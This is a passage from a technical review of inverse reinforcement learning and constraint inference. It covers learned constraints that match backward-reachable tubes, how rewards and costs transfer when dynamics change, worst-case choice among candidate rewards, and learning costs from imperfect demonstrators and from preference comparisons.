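- The failure set is part of the tube, so the second expert avoids the failure set automatically.

The two rules permit the same policies, so no number of demonstrations can show which one an expert obeys. The same is true of any rule that forbids the failure set and part of the rest of the tube. A driver who always brakes in time to avoid hitting a wall may only want to avoid the wall, or may be obeying a speed limit that falls as the wall gets closer.

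Theorem 4.2 shows which of these rules a common type of algorithm picks. It covers one round of a game like that of Kim and colleagues:

1. With no constraint yet, the learner finds the policy that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus.
2. A classifier learns to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits, and its output becomes the cost function.

Let $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ be how often the learner and the expert visit state $s$. With unlimited data, the best classifier gives the state a cost of

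$$c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

The entropy bonus makes the learner visit every state at least occasionally. The expert has the same bonus, so under the theorem's assumptions it visits every state outside the tube and none inside. The cost is then infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else, so the learned constraint is exactly the tube.

Both the method and the demonstrations contribute to this result. As in other adversarial methods, the classifier forbids whatever the expert avoids, so it learns the largest set that the lemma allows. A learner designed to forbid as little as possible could explain the same expert behaviour with the failure set alone.

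The theorem also needs an exact solver, one that finds the best policy and the best classifier without error. Its assumption that the expert covers every safe state is harder to meet. For example, a clearing might be surrounded by trees that stand too close together for a car to pass. The clearing is safe, but the expert can't reach it. A simulated learner that can drive through the trees will visit the clearing, and the classifier will then mark the clearing as forbidden. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is difficult to guarantee. They add that with several tasks, the experts only have to cover the safe states together, although this wouldn't help with the clearing.

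The paper's definition puts a state in the tube if the worst possible disturbance, such as a strong wind, could force a failure from there, but the proof of the lemma treats failure from the tube as certain. That is correct if there are no disturbances or if they are always the worst possible. An expert who faces ordinary gusts and accepts a very small risk could pass through the tube and usually avoid failure.

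### Two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a version of the Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle with a position and a heading. The car moved forward at a speed of 0.6 unless its controls changed this, and it had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could raise or lower its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For a less agile version, both limits were 0.7. Wind could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

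The experts learned to drive between about 200 pairs of starts and goals, with full knowledge of the obstacle. The learner then ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm on the demonstrations for five rounds. Its network scored each state between −1 and 1, and the researchers counted states scoring above 0.6 as unsafe. For comparison, they calculated the true tubes on a grid of 8 million states, using a standard method that treats the car and the wind as opponents in a game.

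The less agile car had the larger tube, and in both cases the learned constraint looked similar to the tube. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues note that researchers commonly test these methods on agile systems, which may explain why earlier studies seemed to recover the failure set. They attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage. Adding more tasks would have taken a lot of computation, because the learner has to train a new policy for each one.

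The pictures are better evidence than the classification scores. The paper plots accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score (which combines precision and recall), averaged over three training runs, to support its claim that the learned constraint matches the tube. But according to the caption, these scores compare the learned constraint with the true failure set. For the less agile car, a high score would therefore be evidence against the theory.

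The result also depends heavily on the wind. In this model, speed responds to the controls at once, so even the less agile car can cancel its forward motion and stand still. Without wind, both tubes would therefore be identical to the obstacle. With wind, the less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so a strong gust can push it into the obstacle. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest gust of about 0.85. The experiment relies on experts who always allow for the worst wind, the assumption left unstated in the proof.

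### Using the constraint in a different vehicle

The paper discusses three kinds of transfer but doesn't test them experimentally. It assumes that a less agile vehicle's tube always contains a more agile vehicle's tube.

In the first case, the constraint comes from a vehicle so agile that its tube is just the failure set, and a less agile vehicle uses that constraint. By Lemma 4.1, the less agile vehicle loses nothing as long as it plans ahead using its own dynamics, because its planner can account for the need to brake earlier.

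In the second case, a more agile vehicle uses a constraint from a less agile one, so it stays safe but is too cautious. At 10 m/s, the car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs only 10 metres to stop, but the borrowed constraint would make it react 20 metres from the wall. If it started 15 metres from the wall at that speed, it could stop in time, but no policy would satisfy the constraint.

In the third case, a less agile vehicle uses a constraint learned from a moderately agile one. Qadri and colleagues claim that this also leads to excessive caution, but that seems to be wrong. Suppose the car with weaker brakes starts braking 20 metres from the wall, the last point at which it can still stop safely. As it slows down, its distance from the wall is always twice the extent of the other car's tube at that speed, so the borrowed constraint never restricts it. The same holds in general, because any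 policy that keeps a vehicle safe also keeps it out of its own tube, and the less agile vehicle's tube contains the more agile one's.

The first and third cases are harmless only because the vehicle plans ahead. An emergency system that brakes when the car is about to enter the learned set would be dangerous. With such a system and the other car's tube, the car with weaker brakes would start braking at 10 metres and hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

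To find the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a separate constraint from experts under each of several kinds of dynamics, then keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. Every tube contains the failure set, so their intersection does too. But if the tubes fit inside one another, the intersection is just the smallest tube, and demonstrations from less agile vehicles add nothing. For the two cars, the intersection would still extend 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. Combining constraints could also permit more unsafe states, because the intersection leaves out any state that even one constraint misses. If five learned constraints each missed 2% of the failure set independently, their intersection would miss almost 10%.

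Another suggestion is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics, such as whether the car is touching something, instead of from raw positions and headings. Lindner and colleagues took a similar approach in their driving experiment.

The tube does have an advantage if the dynamics stay the same, because an agent that knows the tube doesn't have to learn by trial and error when to brake. Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function, which makes good actions easier to find than a reward does but is harder to reuse elsewhere.

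### The same problem for rewards

A reward does not automatically transfer to new dynamics either, because potential shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only under the dynamics in its formula. Suppose the true reward in the earlier two-state example, with $\gamma=0.9$, is 0.1 for each step on the right and 0 on the left. A learner could add a penalty of 9 for moving to the right and a bonus of 1 for each step there. Moving then has a discounted return of 0.9 under both the true reward and the altered one.

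Now suppose that each attempt to move fails 20% of the time. Under the true reward, the agent should keep trying until it succeeds. Under the altered reward, it loses 9 even when an attempt fails, so trying until it succeeds is worth about −1.3. The agent therefore stays on the left for ever.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this in their Theorem 4.12. They say inverse reinforcement learning generalises to a set of new environments if all the candidate rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in each one. The theorem covers environments with every cost limit and all dynamics within some distance of the original, however small. Inverse reinforcement learning generalises to all these environments if and only if each candidate equals the true reward plus a constant.

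The theorem assumes that the expert's objective includes entropy regularisation or a similarly steep regulariser. It also assumes that at least one policy visits every state-action pair and strictly satisfies the constraint.

One direction holds because adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour. To prove the other, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour first raise the cost limits until no constraint is active. A candidate reward can then produce correct behaviour under new dynamics only if it differs from the true reward by potential shaping for those dynamics. They construct two sets of dynamics for which only constants are potential shaping under both. In one, the first action keeps the agent in place and the second moves it along a chain of states. In the other, the two actions swap roles. They then use these to construct another pair as close as desired to the original dynamics.

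If the reward is unrestricted and there is more than one state, a learner with one expert can never meet this standard, because shaping always leaves more than a constant undetermined. But the theorem requires identical behaviour under every small change in the dynamics, and a learner that faces only one particular new environment may need less.

Restricting the reward to known features can solve the problem. Let $\Phi$ be a matrix with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each feature. Let $\Xi$ have the same rows, with one column for the shaping produced by each state's potential and one for each safety cost. The sufficient condition is

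$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,\Phi\;\;\Xi\,]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\Xi.$$

This restates the earlier condition, that the features must not be able to reproduce any mixture of shaping and safety costs, in a form that a learner can check if it knows the dynamics and the costs. If the condition holds, the learner can reuse the reward under any dynamics and any limits.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on their 36-cell gridworld with its two restricted rectangles. In one version, only the 20 border cells could carry a reward, which satisfies the condition. In the other, any cell could, which fails the condition because the cost of entering a rectangle is itself a possible reward. Each learner received the expert's exact occupancy measure, and two ignored the constraints. The table shows how far each learner's policy fell short of the best one, counting both reward and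 entropy bonus.

| Learner | Cells that may carry a reward | Loss with the original limits | Loss with the limits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints | Border only | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Knows the constraints | Any | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the constraints | Border only | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the constraints | Any | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The last learner came close to the expert under the original limits but did worst when they were removed. Its flexible reward could reproduce the effect of the constraints, so the learner kept avoiding places that were no longer restricted. The experiment changed only the limits, so it doesn't test the part of the theorem about dynamics.

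### Correcting the reward or learning a cost

Building the constraint into the reward as a penalty, as Hugessen and colleagues proposed, gives the learner a simpler problem to solve. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this *inverse reward correction* in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and ask what the learner loses by using it.

They first compare how many samples the two approaches need. For each sample, the learner picks a state and an action, and a simulator returns a next state and an action that the expert would take in the chosen state. Let $n$ be the number of states, $m$ the number of actions, $R$ the largest reward and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error in the candidate set. Apart from logarithmic factors, the upper bounds for correcting the reward and for learning a cost are, respectively,

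$$\frac{4\gamma^2R^2\,nm}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,nm}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}.$$

Yue and colleagues emphasise the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the second bound, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.9$. The term $\sigma$ can matter even more. A learner that infers costs has to determine whether each action the expert avoids would have earned more reward, and $\sigma$ grows when the difference in reward is small for some of these actions. If rewards and costs go up to 1 and the smallest difference is 0.1, the second bound is about 90,000 times the first.

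Both of these numbers are upper bounds and either could be loose, so they don't prove that learning a cost takes more samples. The error $\varepsilon$ also refers to reward corrections in one case and costs in the other. In the experiments, though, reward correction learned faster in the original environment.

However, a fixed correction can be too small once the environment changes, as in the earlier route-planning example. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go straight up a small grid through a forbidden cell or take a detour. The goal is worth 10, $\gamma$ is 0.7, and the learner has inferred a penalty of 3 for the forbidden cell. Where the routes divide, the direct route is worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4, so the agent takes the detour. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and random moves make the detour less reliable. The direct route is now worth 6.8 and the detour about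 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell.

The larger reward alone would have sent the agent through the forbidden cell, because the detour would be worth only 4.8 even without the random moves. But a change in dynamics can have the same effect. With the original reward, the agent would also go through the forbidden cell if something reduced the detour's value by more than 21% without affecting the direct route.

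A learned ban doesn't have this weakness. Under a complete ban, a learned cost prevents every action that is forbidden and tempting in both the old and new environments (Lemma 5.2 in the paper). The lemma doesn't cover a forbidden action that becomes tempting only under the new dynamics, since the expert had no reason to reveal that it was forbidden.

Even within its scope, the lemma needs the extra assumption that the learner puts the cost on the forbidden action itself. The proof takes this for granted, but the learner could instead put the cost on the state that follows. Suppose a rule forbids opening a certain door, and the learner concludes that the room behind it is forbidden. Both explanations fit the expert's behaviour. If the same door leads to a different room in the next building, the learner will open it. Qadri and colleagues' learner makes the opposite mistake when it puts a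 cost on the approach to an obstacle as well as on the obstacle.

If the constraint limits average cost, learned costs can also fail when only the dynamics change. The following example is adapted from Yue and colleagues, with discounting removed for simplicity. Entering a cell costs 1, the limit is 0.8, and the expert avoids the cell. A learner that estimates the cost at 0.85 also avoids it, so the estimate looks adequate. In the new environment, an attempt to enter the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The learner now expects a cost of $0.9\times0.85=0.765$ and goes ahead, but the true expected cost is 0.9, over the limit.

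Theorem 5.7 describes when a learned cost still gives a nearly optimal policy. It assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments, that the agent has an entropy bonus, and that every possible policy visits every permitted state with at least some minimum frequency. The last condition is so strong that even the two-state example violates it, because an agent that stays in the left state never visits the right one.

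Under these assumptions, the bound on the loss depends on two things. The first is how well the learned cost works with the new reward under the old dynamics. The second is the error in the learned cost multiplied by a measure of how much the dynamics have changed. This measure compares the potential-shaping changes available under the old and new dynamics, and it is zero if they are the same. A cost that is wrong only by shaping therefore becomes more harmful as the dynamics change more. But one of the constants in the bound grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so the theorem is of little use for predicting the actual loss.

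Yue and colleagues tested both approaches on four 49-cell gridworlds. Between learning and testing, the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to 2 in one gridworld, 7 in two and 15 in the other. Policies that used the old reward corrections entered forbidden cells in the new environments, while policies that used learned costs became safe and earned about as much as the expert.

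These tests favour learned costs, because multiplying the only reward by 15 makes a fixed penalty 15 times weaker relative to the reward. Hugessen and colleagues suggest that a learner could compensate by rescaling the penalty, but the experiments don't test this. The experiments also change the rewards and the dynamics together, so they can't show how much of the damage came from the dynamics.

The paper's other test used the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that had to stay out of a region behind it. The new environment had rewards 10% higher and some noise in the robot's observations, while the robot's body and the ground stayed the same. Over three training runs, reward correction again learned faster at first and was less safe after the change.

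## How should a learner act when many candidates fit the demonstrations?

Candidates that explain the expert's demonstrations equally well can lead to different policies once the task or the dynamics change. A learner can pick one candidate and treat it as true, average over all of them, or choose the policy that performs best in the worst case. Most methods pick one candidate, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the designer then doesn't know how much could be lost if the pick is wrong.

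### Picking, averaging and preparing for the worst

In the three-action example, where the limit is 0.25, the task A expert's demonstrations fit any cost $x \ge 0$ for the second action. Suppose the designer specifies that no cost exceeds 1, and the learner then faces task B, which rewards only the second action. The table shows what the learner would do under different rules, assuming every $x$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely where a rule needs probabilities.

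| Rule | How often the learner takes the second action | Highest true cost at which this is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one candidate, such as $x=0.2$ | always | 0.25 |
| Keep the average cost over the candidates within the limit | 50% | 0.50 |
| Allow a 5% chance of breaking the limit | 26% | 0.95 |
| Stay within the limit under every candidate | 25% | 1.00 |

Since the true cost is 0.4, picking 0.2 breaks the limit. Averaging happens to be safe here, but it had a 50% chance of breaking the limit under the learner's probabilities, because low-cost candidates offset high-cost ones in the average. The worst-case rule is safe whatever $x$ is, but it earns only 0.25 when 0.625 was possible. Without the designer's upper bound on costs, it could never take the second action.

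Averaging also depends on probabilities that more demonstrations of task A cannot correct, because every positive $x$ predicts the same behaviour there.

Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007 that a learner facing an unknown reward should average over the candidate rewards, weighted by the probabilities the designer assigns them. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the highest average value is the best policy for the average reward. If the designer's probabilities are right, no other policy has a smaller expected loss. Lazzati and Metelli assume no such probabilities, so they judge policies by their worst case over the candidates.

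Some of the earlier guarantees for the demonstrated task already come from applying the worst-case rule. Lazzati and Metelli point out that algorithms like those of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire minimise the learner's largest possible shortfall over a class of rewards.

### When ambiguity is harmless

Whether ambiguity matters depends on what the designer wants to do with the reward. Let $R$ be the candidate set and let $L(r,x)$ be the loss from choosing $x$ when the true reward is $r$. For planning, $x$ is a policy and the loss is the difference between its value and that of the best policy. Lazzati and Metelli choose the $x$ that achieves

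$$\min_x\ \max_{r\in R}\ L(r,x).$$

They call this minimum the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the intended use. If it is zero, some choice is right under every candidate, so the ambiguity is harmless.

If the expert is optimal, planning in the expert's own environment is harmless in this sense, because the expert's policy is optimal under every candidate. But a learner that picks one candidate can still go wrong. For example, it might pick the zero reward, under which terrible policies are also optimal.

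Skalse and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2023, which requires all the candidates to lead to the same choice. Lazzati and Metelli use an example with one state and three actions to show why this can be too strict. The actions have rewards of (1, 0, 0) under one candidate and (0.9, 1, 0) under the other. The best action differs between the two candidates, but always taking the first action loses at most 0.1.

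Mixing the actions reduces the worst case slightly. If the learner takes the first action with probability $p$ and the second otherwise, it loses $1-p$ under the first candidate and $0.1p$ under the second. These are equal when $p$ is about 0.91, for a loss of 0.09. (Lazzati and Metelli recommend mixing the two actions equally, but that could lose 0.5.)

Ambiguity can do much more harm when the dynamics change. In the two-state example, a reward altered by potential shaping led to the wrong behaviour once attempts to move failed 20% of the time. With these failures, trying to move until it works is worth about 0.88 under the true reward and −1.32 under the altered one, while staying is worth 0 under both.

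A learner that picks the wrong one of these two candidates loses either 0.88 or 1.32. The robust learner instead chooses at random, once at the start, whether to try to move. It does so with probability 40%, which limits its expected loss to 0.53 under either candidate, although picking the right candidate would have lost nothing. If an expected loss of 0.53 is too high, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee.

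### Estimating how much better one policy is

No simple algorithm can solve the worst-case problem for every use of a reward. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles one use, estimating how strongly a person would prefer one policy to another. It rules out some rewards with each kind of feedback it accepts, which can be demonstrations with a known bound on how suboptimal they are, or comparisons between two trajectories or two policies.

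Rob-ReL then searches the remaining candidates for $\ell$ and $u$, the lowest and highest possible differences in value between the two policies. The robust estimate is the midpoint, $(\ell+u)/2$, and it can be wrong by at most $(u-\ell)/2$.

With enough data, Rob-ReL comes within $\varepsilon$ of this worst-case error with high probability. The number of demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and to $1/\varepsilon^2$. But the proof assumes that some reward satisfies all the feedback with a margin, so it doesn't cover an expert declared to be exactly optimal, since no reward can make a policy better than optimal.

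In a small test, a simulated person called Alice valued a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner, Rob-ReL, had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right on a three-lane road to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the remaining candidates gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by up to 0.82.

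Rob-ReL's actual error was only 0.19. A learner that picked an arbitrary candidate could have been wrong by as much as 1.64, if it picked one end of the range and the truth was at the other. But the range includes both positive and negative values, so the feedback was too weak to establish even which policy Alice preferred. Rob-ReL can limit the error caused by an uninformative dataset and report how uninformative it is, but it cannot supply the missing information.

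### Grading rewards instead of finding the whole set

The worst-case rule needs some description of the candidate set, which may be impossible to learn in a large environment. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that any reliable method for estimating the set may have to query the expert at least once for every state, even if the dynamics and the reward are linear in a few known features.

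Their proof uses an agent that acts only once, with two possible actions. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely starting states. In all of them, the first action has the same unknown reward $\theta$, between −1 and 1, and the second has a reward of 0. The expert is assumed to be optimal in every state. If it always takes the first action, $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it takes the second action in just one state and the first in the rest, $\theta$ has to be exactly 0. A learner that has seen the expert take the first action in 999 states still can't tell whether the candidate set is the whole range from 0 to 1 or only 0.

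Yet the last state hardly matters. If $\theta$ were 1, the expert's deviation there would cost it only 0.001 on average. Lazzati and colleagues therefore grade each reward by how much the expert would lose under it:

$$\bar C(r)=\max_\pi J(\pi,r)-J(\pi_E,r).$$

In this formula, $J$ is the total expected reward over a fixed number of steps. They call the result the reward's *non-compatibility* with the expert. The original candidate set consists of the rewards whose non-compatibility is zero.

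For example, suppose an expert chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One reward function gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the cake 1 and the other two 0. The candidate set excludes both because the expert's choice isn't optimal under either. But the first has a non-compatibility of 0.01 and the second has a non-compatibility of 1, so the first fits the expert far better.

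The algorithm, CATY-IRL, never lists the acceptable rewards. Someone proposes a reward, and CATY-IRL decides whether its non-compatibility is below a chosen threshold:

1. Explore the environment without any reward, to learn the dynamics well enough to plan for whatever reward is proposed later.
2. Use the demonstrations to estimate how much the expert earns under the proposed reward.
3. Work out how much the best policy would earn, subtract the expert's earnings, and compare the difference with the threshold.

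Let $H$ be the number of steps in a run, $n$ the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. To estimate every non-compatibility to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the number of exploratory runs needed is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^3nm}{\varepsilon^2}\Bigl(n+\ln\frac1\delta\Bigr)\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{H^5d}{\varepsilon^2}\Bigl(d+\ln\frac1\delta\Bigr),$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The first bound is for a finite table of states, and doubling the number of states roughly quadruples it. The second is for dynamics and rewards that are linear in $d$ known features, and it doesn't depend on the number of states at all. Both count only the runs used to learn the dynamics, so the demonstrations come on top.

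CATY-IRL can misclassify a reward whose non-compatibility is within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. A designer who would rather reject a good reward than accept a bad one can lower the threshold by $\varepsilon$.

The grade also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing the muffin example's second reward by 100 lowers its non-compatibility from 1 to 0.01, which matches the first reward's, although it still makes the muffin no better than the soup. Grades are therefore comparable only between rewards on a similar scale. A good grade also doesn't mean that a reward is safe to maximise. Lazzati and colleagues note that a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 0 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01. A learner maximising this reward would eat the soup, and one maximising the first would eat the cake, but the expert ate neither.

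### Demonstrators who are all imperfect

Several suboptimal demonstrators can still narrow down the reward if the designer can say how poor each might be. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator $k$ a bound $\varepsilon_k$ and keep only the rewards under which that demonstrator loses at most $\varepsilon_k$ compared with the best policy. They fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

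The candidate set is the intersection of what the demonstrators allow, so it can only shrink or stay the same as more of them are added. A new demonstrator with policy $\pi'$ and bound $\varepsilon'$ shrinks it if and only if

$$\varepsilon'<\max_{r\in R}\Bigl[\max_\pi J(\pi,r)-J(\pi',r)\Bigr].$$

A new demonstrator narrows the set of candidates only if at least one current candidate implies that the demonstrator is worse than declared. For example, suppose there is one state with three actions, and someone with a bound of 0.2 on their loss always takes the first. A second person who does the same and has the same bound adds nothing. But if the second person always takes the second action, the learner can discard a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the others, because it would give that person a loss of 1, which exceeds the bound.

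A simpler test is sufficient but not necessary. If the new demonstrator spends a share $\alpha$ of its time on state-action pairs that nobody else has visited, and the others have visited $z$ pairs between them, any bound below $\alpha/z$ will shrink the set. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $z=60$, the test requires a bound below 0.005. This is less strict than it looks, because rewards that add up to 1 are small on average.

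Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also ask how close the learner can get to what it would have learned from an optimal demonstrator. Let $\pi^*$ be that demonstrator's policy, which the learner never sees, and let $G$ be the most that $\pi^*$ could fall short of optimal under any remaining candidate. If $G=0$, $\pi^*$ is optimal under every remaining candidate.

One guarantee applies when the demonstrators are collectively close to optimal. For any mixture of them with occupancy measure $d$ and average bound $\varepsilon$,

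$$G\le\|d-d^*\|_1+\varepsilon,$$

where $d^*$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi^*$ and the first term adds up the differences between the two sets of visit frequencies. If the differences add up to 0.1 and the bound is 0.05, $G$ is at most 0.15.

The other guarantee needs nobody close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators expose every seriously wrong reward. Suppose $\pi^*$ would lose more than $\delta$ under some reward $\tilde r$. There must then be a demonstrator $k$, and a reward $r'$ that makes $\pi^*$ optimal, with two properties:

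- Under $r'$, the demonstrator's loss is within $\delta$ of its declared bound $\varepsilon_k$.
- The advantage of $\pi^*$ over the demonstrator is larger under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$.

Under $\tilde r$, the demonstrator therefore falls short of $\pi^*$ by more than $\varepsilon_k-\delta$, and $\pi^*$ falls short of the best policy by more than $\delta$. The demonstrator thus falls short of the best policy by more than $\varepsilon_k$, so the learner discards $\tilde r$. If every such reward has a demonstrator like this, then $G\le\delta$.

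Neither guarantee identifies the true reward, because the ambiguities left by an optimal expert remain even at $G=0$. Both guarantees also require the declared bounds to be correct, and the second requires them to be nearly tight. Like the normative assumptions of Armstrong and Mindermann, these bounds have to come from outside the demonstrations. For a designer who doesn't know the bounds, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data.

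To act, their learner picks the candidate reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where demonstrators could use only the portals they knew about. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The comparison method, maximum entropy, fits one reward to all the demonstrations by assuming a particular kind of noise. The table shows how much the optimal policy would lose under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

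| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Candidate set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Candidate set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The result on the one-portal version is more impressive because every demonstrator there performs poorly. Maximum entropy hardly improves in that version because it assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

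A second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to software tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of the five tools correctly. The trained model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would get.

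### What comparisons add to demonstrations

A person can compare behaviours that no expert would demonstrate. In the three-action example, the learner could ask the person whether always taking the second action is more or less costly than taking the third action half the time and the first otherwise. The answer shows whether $x$ is above or below 0.5. Seven such questions, each halving the remaining range, would locate $x$ to within 0.01 without an expert for task B. This assumes that the person can judge such fine differences and never makes a mistake.

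Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a constraint from judgements about whole trajectories. For each pair, the learner gets a label for which trajectory is preferable on safety grounds, plus a label for whether each one is safe. The usual way to fit a cost to such data is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

$$P(\tau_1\text{ preferred to }\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{C(\tau_1)-C(\tau_2)}},$$

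where $C(\tau)$ is the learned total cost of trajectory $\tau$. With the limit set to zero, the model treats a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory that is exactly at the limit.

Li and colleagues argue that a cost learned from rankings and safety labels tends to underestimate risk, because it can match all of them and still have the wrong average. Suppose the limit is 20, nine runs out of ten cost 10 and the tenth costs 200. The true average is 29, which is over the limit. If a model gives the tenth run a cost of 30, it still ranks every run correctly and labels the tenth unsafe, but its average is 12, which is below the limit. Real costs often have such extreme values, since a robot that hits one obstacle is likely to hit others soon afterwards.

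Noise could in principle reveal the sizes of the costs, as it did for the entropy-regularised expert. But Li and colleagues assume error-free feedback, which by itself reveals only the order of the costs.

Their remedy is a *dead zone*, which requires the model to give an unsafe trajectory a cost above some positive number $\delta$ instead of just above zero. They prove that training on the safety labels then gives every unsafe trajectory a higher cost than it would have without the dead zone. This correction is in the right direction, but the proof doesn't show that the learned costs approach the true ones. In their tests, $\delta=1$ worked well, $\delta=0.1$ made too little difference and $\delta=2$ made the agent too cautious.

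The table shows reward followed by true cost on three simulated navigation tasks, both averaged over five training runs. RLSF is an earlier method that learns only whether each step is safe or unsafe.

| Task and cost limit | True costs known | Dead zone | Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Pushing an object, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
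| Pressing buttons, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

The dead-zone method kept the average cost within the limit on all three tasks, while the standard model exceeded it by 20% to 35%. On a simulated walking robot, however, the standard model also stayed within the limit and earned slightly more reward.

Comparisons have to cover the behaviour the new policy will try. When Li and colleagues used only judgements collected in advance, the average cost was over the limit on both tasks, at 22.7 on the goal task and 37.5 on the pushing task. The method met the limits only after it also received judgements of runs by the policy it was training. Someone therefore has to keep judging the agent's behaviour as it learns, and some of that behaviour will be unsafe.
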